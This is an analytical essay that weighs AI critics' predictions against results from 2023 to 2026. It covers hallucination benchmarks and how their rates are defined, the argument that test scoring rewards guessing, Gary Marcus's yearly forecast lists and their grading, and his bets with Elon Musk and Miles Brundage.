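In The Jakarta Post's *Generative AI too flawed to be transformative* (2025), Marcus recalls Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, betting him "any amount of money" in 2023 that hallucinations would go away in three months. Marcus says he offered $100,000 and Hoffman wouldn't take it. Crovitz predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024, because companies and governments would pay for trustworthy information. He had a commercial interest in this, since he helps run NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for its chatbot.

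On 16 April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a former Google AI researcher's forecast. Exactly a year later, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes how it tested the two models and includes the higher hallucination rates.

### Which questions, and which rate?

The simplest tests consist of short factual questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA has about 4,000 of them. According to *Introducing SimpleQA*, models answer without web browsing, and each answer is marked correct, incorrect or not attempted. PersonQA, another OpenAI test, covers public facts about people.

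In other tests, the model summarises a document and a grader checks each claim in the summary against it. The model can take all its information from the document, so a low error rate is no evidence that it answers well from memory. Invented citations are easier to check, because somebody can look up whether the article or court case exists. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers fined $5,000 after submitting invented cases. But a count of nonexistent sources misses real sources that don't support what the model claims.

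Even on a single test, "hallucination rate" can mean several things. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for a small version of GPT-5 and for the older o4-mini. The first three rows of this table are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them:

| | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
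| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The two models got almost the same number of questions right, but the newer one was wrong far less often because it declined to answer more than half the questions. OpenAI calls the measure in the second row the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2025) uses the measure in the last row for its own test, AA-Omniscience, so the two headline figures aren't directly comparable.

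*KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other named things. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the correct description for 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%.

A hallucination rate means little without the share of questions the model answered correctly, because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate but would be useless. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, one of the smallest models listed on AA-Omniscience, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. *KGHaluBench* also criticises models that decline too often. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions.

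### From o1 to o3

OpenAI reported the following results for three reasoning models. It published the shares of right and wrong answers, and the last column is the remainder, assuming that the model declined every other question:

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
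| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

For every 100 questions on PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI described this as a tendency to make more claims overall, and said more research was needed to explain it. The increase in wrong answers is real, but it doesn't mean o3 had learned fewer facts than o1.

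Reasoning alone is a poor explanation. In 2024, OpenAI found that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined SimpleQA questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It suggested that a model might use its reasoning to recognise that it doesn't know an answer. But o3, a later reasoning model, declined less often than o1, so something else about the training must have changed.

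Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines about OpenAI's new models hallucinating more, and noted that the company had apparently published no further details of the test. OpenAI's reported SimpleQA error rate for o4-mini also changed, from 79% in April 2025 to 75% that September. With about 4,000 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the model or the test conditions had probably changed. This is a reason to give little weight to differences of a few points, but the hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled.

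### The newer models

Figures for the GPT-5 models come from prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are easier than SimpleQA. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, a secondhand report of OpenAI's system card and not a strong source, gives these rates:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
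| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns differ because a response contains several claims. If a response makes seven claims and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%. The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. GPT-5.2's share of responses with a major error was about a third lower than GPT-5.1's but only about a fifth lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5.

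OpenAI claimed further gains in 2026. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged a factual error. Claimer cautions that the first figure comes from OpenAI's internal test and that such results depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

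OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again used flagged conversations and reported that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was largest when the models did little reasoning. OpenAI warned that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The selection may also favor Astra. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's, Sol was being compared partly on conversations where it had already failed, just as GPT-3 was on a list of prompts it had already failed.

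*Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On a set of factual questions in several languages, the model got 12.1% wrong and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%, which leaves about a third right. Its error rate was lower than o3's 51% on SimpleQA, but the questions were different and Mythos Preview declined to answer more than half of them.

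### An independent test

AA-Omniscience is more useful for following progress because Artificial Analysis, which runs it, doesn't make the models. The benchmark has 6,000 expert-level questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. They test what a model has stored in its parameters. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The final score ranges from −100 to 100.

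In November 2025 only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis's list, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 33 points by April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led in September with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis now labels the test v1.1, so the earliest and latest scores may not be strictly comparable.

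The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the share of right answers gives the share of wrong ones. In April GPT-5.5 got 57% right and scored 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong and declined about 6%. Fable 5.1 got 67% right and scored 43, which means it got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%. Each model had the most right answers on its respective list. The share of wrong answers was about 13 points lower for Fable 5.1, mostly because its share of right answers was 10 points higher. Its share of declined questions was only about three points higher. When Fable 5.1 didn't produce the right answer, it still gave a wrong one nearly three-quarters of the time.

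A model with web search can look up many of these answers, so rates with and without search should be reported separately. A model that searches can also go wrong in new ways, since it may find nothing, misread a page or trust an unreliable one. In one of OpenAI's tests, the task needs a search but the search tool doesn't work, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates in its description, so "ten times" could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%.

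### Why training on text produces inventions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The paper attributes the problem partly to how models learn from text and partly to how people grade them.

The first part concerns facts with no pattern. Spelling follows rules, so a large enough network learns it and stops making mistakes. A stranger's birthday follows no rule, and a network that hasn't seen it can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a statement with the easier job of judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose that somebody gives the network true and invented statements in equal numbers and it misjudges some of them. Then, roughly,

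error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

The network can only guess when judging a birthday it has never seen, so it is wrong half the time. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100% for writing the birthday, which fits the fact that a random guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365.

The number of facts that appear exactly once in a training text can be used to estimate how many facts the text leaves out. If it mentions many birthdays only once, it has probably missed many others. The researchers found that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model trained only on this text should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. This holds even if every sentence in the text is true.

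The result partly supports the critics, because it shows that imitating text leads to invention, whatever the size of the network. But it applies only when a model gives an answer. OpenAI's 2025 post states that hallucinations are *not* inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. Two of the same researchers had published "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" in 2023, but that paper is about models that keep their probabilities close to those of the training text, and further training can move them further away.

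### Why marking rewards guessing

Further training hasn't made models reliably decline to answer when they don't know, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

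They propose telling the model the penalty in advance. The instructions would set a confidence level *t* and a cost of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that gives an answer with probability *p* of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, because multiplying it by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at *t* = 0.5, three at *t* = 0.75 and nine at *t* = 0.9. The paper mistakenly prints two for *t* = 0.75, but a penalty of two would make it worth answering at any confidence above 67%. With a penalty of three, an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.2.

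The rule can reverse a ranking. Here are the PersonQA and SimpleQA results again, as points per hundred questions:

| | Wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, PersonQA | 47 | 31 | −1 |
| o3, PersonQA | 59 | 26 | −40 |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini, SimpleQA | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o3 beats o1 and o4-mini beats the newer model under ordinary marking, but both results reverse under any of the penalties shown. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had told the models that they would lose points for wrong answers, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5, so it still rewards a guess that is 51% likely to be right.

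The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but not how much of the hallucination in real products comes from them. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess. Blaming other people's tests is also convenient for a company that sells the models. A good experiment would train two copies of one model, penalizing wrong answers in only one, and then compare their right and wrong answers on new questions.

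Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better under ordinary marking if it guesses. Search also doesn't help with mistakes about the prompt itself. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, went through the letters one by one and correctly found one D.

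### Which wordings still hold?

Models still hallucinate, as was almost certain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that any model which gives every string of text some probability, however small, will sometimes produce a false one. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argues that this kind of inevitability can't explain the problems people have in practice. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would keep making things up if they were just bigger models with more data, but neither was.

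Whether hallucinations are still common depends on the questions and on whether you count responses or individual claims. If 5.8% of responses contain a major error, as AIgazine reported for GPT-5.2, somebody who asks ten questions a day has about a 45% chance of getting at least one such response daily. I would call that common, although fewer than 1% of the individual claims were wrong. On AA-Omniscience's expert questions, about a quarter of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, which is also common. Whether Suleyman's forecast came true likewise depends on the questions. With his reported allowance of 20%, GPT-5 met it in 2025 on ordinary chat prompts, but o3 missed it badly on SimpleQA.

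Marcus's phrase "easily induced" has had the least testing. In 2023 NewsGuard prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard with false stories from its database, and the chatbots repeated between 80% and 98% of them. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. By 2026 Mythos Preview was rejecting 80% of the false premises in a test that Anthropic had made harder, according to hugobowne, but it still missed one in five. Someone who knows a specialised subject can probably still get a false answer from a leading model within a few questions. If 24% of answers are wrong, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer to three questions is 56%. Marcus's phrase holds for that person, but it is less clearly true for someone asking everyday questions. At GPT-5.2's rate of major errors, they would need to ask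 about a dozen questions to have an even chance of getting one.

OpenAI called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models" in September 2025, and the 2026 results show that models have improved but still make things up. Traders on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, a play-money prediction market, at one point put the chance at 8%. The question quoted Bender but didn't define "fixed". One trader asked whether the problem would count as fixed if only experts could still get a model to hallucinate, and whether a false statement should count as a hallucination if the model had marked it as uncertain.

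Marcus has tended to use a stricter standard in public than the one he wrote down in 2022. In May 2026 he sarcastically congratulated the industry on a "hallucination-free year" (Marcus 2026), in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 was an artificial general intelligence. No popular product could meet that standard. Bender's claim that the problem "isn't fixable" is harder to judge, because whether it can be fixed depends on how the model is used. A law firm can have a program look up every case that a model cites and reject the ones that don't exist, but it has no equally simple check for a real case that the model has misdescribed.

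## 2024 to 2027: yearly prediction lists and long bets

On 10 March 2024, Marcus tweeted seven predictions for the year, including "No robust solution to hallucinations". The list had a deadline, which most of the critics' earlier claims lacked. After the year ended, Marcus wrote that all seven had held up, with a "possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, for a critique, and Habryka gave the list 3.25 out of 7.

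### The 2024 list

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |

Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described 2024 better. The opposite of "7–10 GPT-4 level models", for example, is fewer than seven or more than ten. This forces the grader to say what would have counted as a miss. The method works well for numbers but less well for a word like "modest", whose opposite the grader has to choose.

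Habryka took his count from the research group Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least roughly as much computing power as GPT-4. He found more than 20, from over ten companies. Marcus replied that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction, and that people had been surprised to hear they would become widespread. He was right that such models would become more common, but at least four on Habryka's list, including Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, were already out by 10 March. Computing power is also only a rough guide to ability, as Habryka said, and some of the models he counted were probably weaker than GPT-4. The phrase "split 7–10 ways" in Marcus's last prediction suggests that he meant companies. If so, he was very close, since the models Habryka named came from eleven.

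The two men disagreed most about the prediction of "no massive advance". Habryka saw 2024 as the year of reasoning models and thought o1 and o3 made the prediction plainly false. Marcus was annoyed to get no credit for it. He said that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had taken a risk by saying it wasn't, and that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick. In January 2024, one prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%, which supports his claim about what people expected.

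But Marcus predicted that there would be no massive advance, and mentioned GPT-5 only in brackets. If OpenAI had released a poor GPT-5, his prediction would still have been true, so a massive advance under another name should make it false. Otherwise OpenAI could have proved him wrong just by calling o1 "GPT-5".

It is harder to say whether the advance was massive. Outsiders couldn't use o3 in 2024, and OpenAI eventually released a different version. But o1-preview, released in September, solved about half of the disguised block problems, while earlier models had solved a few percent at most. Some of Habryka's readers thought reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones outside mathematics and code. One suggested an answer halfway between yes and no, which seems fair.

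Another reader suggested wording the prediction as a claim that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through larger-scale training on text. That was fairly clearly true, but the reader added that few people he knew would have disputed it at the time, so it would have earned Marcus little credit.

Marcus predicted modest corporate adoption, and Habryka's opposite version was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. The range between "modest" and "among the fastest" is wide, and if adoption fell within it, neither version would be true. Habryka gave Marcus no credit, saying that if AI in 2024 didn't count against the prediction, he couldn't think of a technology that would.

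Marcus answered that many companies had tried AI, but that a trial project isn't adoption, and that surveys had shown disappointing returns. A reader quoted surveys in which yearly growth in use ranged from 38% among lawyers to 145% among individuals. The rate was 78% in the Census Bureau's survey of firms. At that rate, a 5% share would reach about 9% in a year, which is very fast growth but still a modest level of use. Nobody could have known in December 2024 whether the adoption would last.

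The marks for profits differ mainly because Habryka counted Nvidia, which makes the chips, and Marcus didn't. One reader, who rejected Marcus's objections on other items, agreed that Marcus had clearly not meant the chip makers. A grader who gave Marcus a full mark for profits and half marks for adoption and the advance would give him 5.15 out of 7. Habryka thought a score of 4 was defensible and 5 was very hard to justify.

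### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

For 2025 Marcus sorted his predictions by confidence, with 17 high, six medium and two low. These were the main high-confidence ones about what AI could do:

- There would be no artificial general intelligence.
- No single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.
- Unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would continue to haunt generative AI.
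- Agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases".
- Nobody would release a humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the cartoon housekeeper.

A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 as correct. That is about right for the items listed here, though the prediction about agents is doubtful. Agents failed at most office work in 2025, but by November experienced programmers were delegating much of their coding to agents. Programming employs millions of people, so it is hard to call it a "very narrow" use case.

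His total also leaves out the eight predictions he was less sure of. A forecaster who sorts predictions by confidence is claiming that the confident ones will come true more often, and nobody can check that claim without scoring the others too.

One of the low-confidence items shows that a model's name is a poor yardstick. Marcus wrote that there might still be no "GPT-5 level" model by the end of 2025, meaning a huge leap across the board that the community recognised as one. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* turned this into a question. In November 2025, three months after OpenAI released GPT-5, forecasters put the chance of a "GPT-5 level" model by the end of the year at 75%. The other 25% presumably reflected doubt about whether GPT-5 was good enough to count.

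The limit of four tasks was easier to check but allowed for a lot of progress. A reader jokingly rewrote Marcus's list as an optimist would have written it, and this item became "Up to 4 of the AI 2027 Marcus-Brundage tasks could be solved". Both versions would be true if a system solved two tasks that year. Marcus added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved, which is closer to what happened.

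### An outside check

Jessica Taylor collects AI predictions from many people and evaluates them when they fall due. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked Marcus's four-task prediction correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not four of the tasks. This was the only one of Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025 that she evaluated.

Taylor evaluated twelve predictions about 2025, including Marcus's. She marked one of the other eleven partly correct and ten false, likely false or mostly false. Nine of those ten had expected too much of AI. One predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the highest score was 37.2%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor called this false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines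 isn't what matters.

The tenth was her own, and it erred in the opposite direction. In *2023 in AI predictions*, she made a prediction for July 2025 about a puzzle that asks for 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She wouldn't have been surprised if models solved that exact prompt, but she expected them to fail on something similar that people find easy. She marked this false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Her prediction resembled Marcus's suspicion that companies would fix the published examples and leave the general weakness in place.

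Taylor warned that her sample was probably biased, because people who expect little to happen next year seldom announce it. She also collected the predictions mostly as she came across them. Her result shows that Marcus was more accurate about 2025 than Amodei or Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of that year. But a sample like this can't show that sceptics generally forecast better than optimists.

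A careful forecaster can also underestimate AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits software forecasts that its author had made on 14 January 2026. About a month later, the author already felt they were "much too conservative". The author works at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can handle, so the error wasn't due to ignorance of the field.

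### The 2026 list

Marcus made fewer predictions for 2026, and only two were mainly about capabilities. He wrote that nobody would reach artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027, and that domestic robots such as Tesla's Optimus would be "all demo and very little product". He also expected more work on world models and neurosymbolic AI. The billion dollars that LeCun's company raised fits that last prediction.

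He added that few people would publicly disagree with him about general intelligence any more, which proved wrong within months. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that AI had already reached it, and Brockman said OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way there. In September Brockman said he believed GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence.

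These claims don't refute the forecast, because the speakers set different standards. Huang required only an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. Marcus's definition, unchanged since 2022, requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". His forecast still stands mainly because of the reliability requirement. Leading models still often guess when they don't know an answer, which a careful expert wouldn't do.

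The robot prediction was holding in early September. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Brooks had been making the same prediction, so he isn't an independent judge, but anyone could refute him by pointing to a home where one of these robots does the housework.

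### Five tasks for Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
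2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, or by working with a user who isn't an expert.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, which he called a clarification. The condition is reasonable for a bet about *general* intelligence, but it makes the bet harder for Musk to win, and Marcus added it two years after offering the bet.

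Others soon matched the stake, including the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa. In a Fortune article written with Wadhwa, Marcus (2022) put it at $500,000 and accused Musk of misleading the public. Musk didn't reply. When Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, Marcus answered with another open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. In August 2026 Musk forecast superhuman performance at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus recalls offering him a million dollars on both occasions and hearing nothing. No one took the other side of the bet, so the five tasks are only a forecast by Marcus. In the same 2022 letter, he also guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car in 2022 or 2023 that could drive itself anywhere, and it didn't.

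Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) joked that, by tradition, every discussion of general intelligence has to define the term again because nobody can agree on what it means. Metaculus then asked forecasters about the five tasks. A December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* shows forecasts of 99% for the novel before 2030, 99% for the film and 90% for the proofs. The forecast that AI would manage more than two of the five was 96%. Cooking was the exception, at 26% in July 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*.

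If those forecasters are right, the film, the novel and the proofs would be enough for Marcus to lose, even if no robot can cook. The forecasters could be too confident, especially about the proofs, because "arbitrary" includes proofs in papers that rely on decades of results nobody has yet put into computer-readable form.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. On 30 December, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks. Four come from the bet Marcus had offered Musk, with some changes of wording. They left out the kitchen task so that the result wouldn't depend on robots.

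Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, whereas if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of his. At those odds, Brundage would need a chance of winning of at least 10/11, or 91%, to break even:

10/11 × $2,000 = 1/11 × $20,000

But according to a footnote, both men pledged to donate their own amount whoever wins, so charities will get $22,000 and the winner will choose where all of it goes. The odds therefore show how confident Brundage was in public but make little difference to what he can lose.

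A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide the outcome, which may take months. The panel is supposed to consider what is technically feasible at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task, so a task can count even if no company has built the product. Systems can be partly tailored to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

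| Task | Demanding part of the wording | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Invents nothing, knows when to laugh | Plausible, accuracy unknown |
| Understand a new novel | "Reliably", beyond the literal text | Probably the nearest to done |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | New York Times quality, no obvious hallucinations | Open |
| Learn a new video game | "Almost any" game, within hours | Strong on simple games |
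| Write legal briefs | Persuasive, with no invented cases | Within reach if software checks citations |
| Write over 10,000 lines of code | "Reliably", "bug-free" | Often manages the size, not the standard |
| Write books | Pulitzer level, fiction and non-fiction, little or no human involvement | Not done |
| Write screenplays | Oscar level, little or no human involvement | Not done |
| Make scientific discoveries | Nobel level, paradigm-shifting, little or no human involvement | No agreed case |
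| Convert proofs for computer checking | 20 papers out of 20 | Promising, not tested on these terms |

On 2 September 2026, the day before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, Marcus said that "approximately zero" of the tasks had been solved. That is defensible if "solved" means that a product on sale meets every word of the task, but the judges can count something that one person could build in about ten weeks.

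#### Films, novels and facts

The film task goes back to a challenge Marcus set in 2014. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten in July 2025, he wrote that "of course" nobody had solved it. One reader pointed out that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video, but had no figures for its accuracy. Another said that a model working from a transcript would miss what the actors and the camera convey. A popular series is also a poor test, since a model may have read fans' explanations of the plot. The bet deals with this by banning reviews and requiring a film the system hasn't seen, so the test could be run on a new release.

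The best evidence on writing about facts is a small trial in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Claude Opus 4.5 had to turn supplied data into a publishable article. The result looked passable, but its style and accuracy were "off" in so many ways that the tester would rather have started again. The tester gave AI a 5% chance of doing the job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about the end of 2028. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and an obituary is not a data article, so the trial is better evidence of how high the standard is than of what the newest models can do. The word "obvious" helps Brundage, because an obituary with a wrong date that only the family would notice might still pass.

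The rule for legal briefs is stricter about fabrication, since a brief fails if it cites a single made-up case. But it is easier to meet, because a program can look up every citation.

#### New games

The strongest evidence that a model can do this task is GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games are small and abstract, and ARC Prize made them for testing. "Almost any new video game" also includes long adventures and games that need fast reactions. Judges would probably want to see a model play a dozen commercial games released in the month of the test.

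#### "Reliably" and "bug-free"

Ten thousand lines is no longer a remarkable amount of code for AI, so the result of the code task depends on "reliably" and "bug-free". In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, considered large programming jobs that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing such jobs when they take a person years or even decades. For a 90% chance of success, it expected a limit closer to hours or days.

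Suppose that a program has one bug per 1,000 lines on average and that the bugs are independent. The chance that 10,000 lines contain none is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

The rate would have to fall to about one bug in 14,400 lines for an even chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug, and "reliably" means much better than even. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected in 2022 that people can't consistently write 10,000 bug-free lines either. This is a good objection to using the task as a test of human-level intelligence, especially since Marcus's own definition requires only reliability comparable to a person's. He listed it as a task for experts, but no expert passes it if it is taken literally. The judges have broad discretion and may decide that "bug-free" means free of bugs that a user would notice. If they don't, Brundage has probably lost on this task.

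The standard for proofs is just as strict, but the two men made the task easier. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to papers that build on results already in computer-readable libraries, or that can be connected to those results with a limited amount of extra reading. The system has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a failure. A system that succeeds with 95% of such papers would convert all 20 only 36% of the time, and it would need a success rate of about 96.6% for an even chance. However, the computer checks the steps of each proof, so the system can keep trying until they pass, though somebody still has to confirm that it proved the paper's theorem.

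#### "Little or no human involvement"

Marcus wins if AI fails at least three of the ten tasks, so Brundage loses if it produces no prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, even if it succeeds at the other seven. Forecasters can therefore expect Marcus to lose at the five tasks by 2029 and still favour him here. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 83% in January 2025 and 85.5% that November. A rough calculation gives similar odds. If each of the seven easier tasks has a 90% chance of success, each of the three hardest has a 10% chance, and all are independent, Brundage wins about 14% of the time.

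The creative tasks look the hardest for him. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of one forecaster's predictions, discusses games that consist mostly of text. The forecaster asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable for their opinions, and they pointed to visual novels on sale that are advertised by their makers as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most had needed more human help than a one-paragraph prompt. Both models agreed that AI had clearly not yet produced ten hours of original interactive fiction as good as an admired example of the genre. Asking models to grade AI is odd, but any bias would probably be in AI's favour.

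The terms also leave unclear whether selecting a book from many generated ones counts as "little" human involvement. With a million dollars of computing, a team could generate thousands of novels and have an editor pick the best one, which is skilled work that might take most of a year. The judges would also have to agree that the book was good enough for a Pulitzer, and real juries differ on that.

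Of the three, Brundage probably has the best chance with the discovery, because science has clearer tests of success than fiction. AI has already solved research problems that experts had been unable to solve, including Knuth's, and Brockman described a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and then got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. But in both cases a person had found the problem and knew it was worth solving. A result can also be correct, new and difficult without shifting a paradigm. Nobel committees often wait decades before deciding which results did, while the bet's terms suggest that its judges might need months.

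## How wording changed the scores

Marcus and Brundage told their judges what to look for. Most predictions since 2020 left that to whoever graded them, so the score often depended on the wording. Nearly all of these predictions take one of five forms. Some critics named a particular item, such as a prompt or a scene to draw, and some named a whole class of tasks, such as planning. Others said that models would still be unreliable, that they would never manage something, or that one design would fall short, using phrases such as "by itself" or "pure scaling" to limit the claim to that design.

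| Prediction | Form | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 (implied): bigger models will still fail these prompts | Named item | GPT-4 on 15 of the old prompts | Wrong, all 15 right |
| Vitor, 2022: image models won't manage five particular scenes by June 2025 | Named item | Up to ten pictures per scene | Wrong, GPT-4o drew all five |
| Taylor, 2023: in July 2025 models will fail puzzles similar to a published one | Class of tasks | Her own check | Wrong, by her own marking |
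| Kambhampati, 2022: language models can't plan | Class of tasks | 360 new problems, no tools | GPT-4.1 solved 20, Gemini 3.1 Pro 245 |
| Marcus, 2025: no single system will do more than four of ten set tasks this year | Class of tasks | Taylor's review | Right |
| Marcus, 2022: GPT-4's reasoning will "still be unreliable" | Still unreliable | 21 problems from Arkoudas | Right |
| Marcus, 2025: failures in pictures will be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Still unreliable | None fixed | Open, looks likely |
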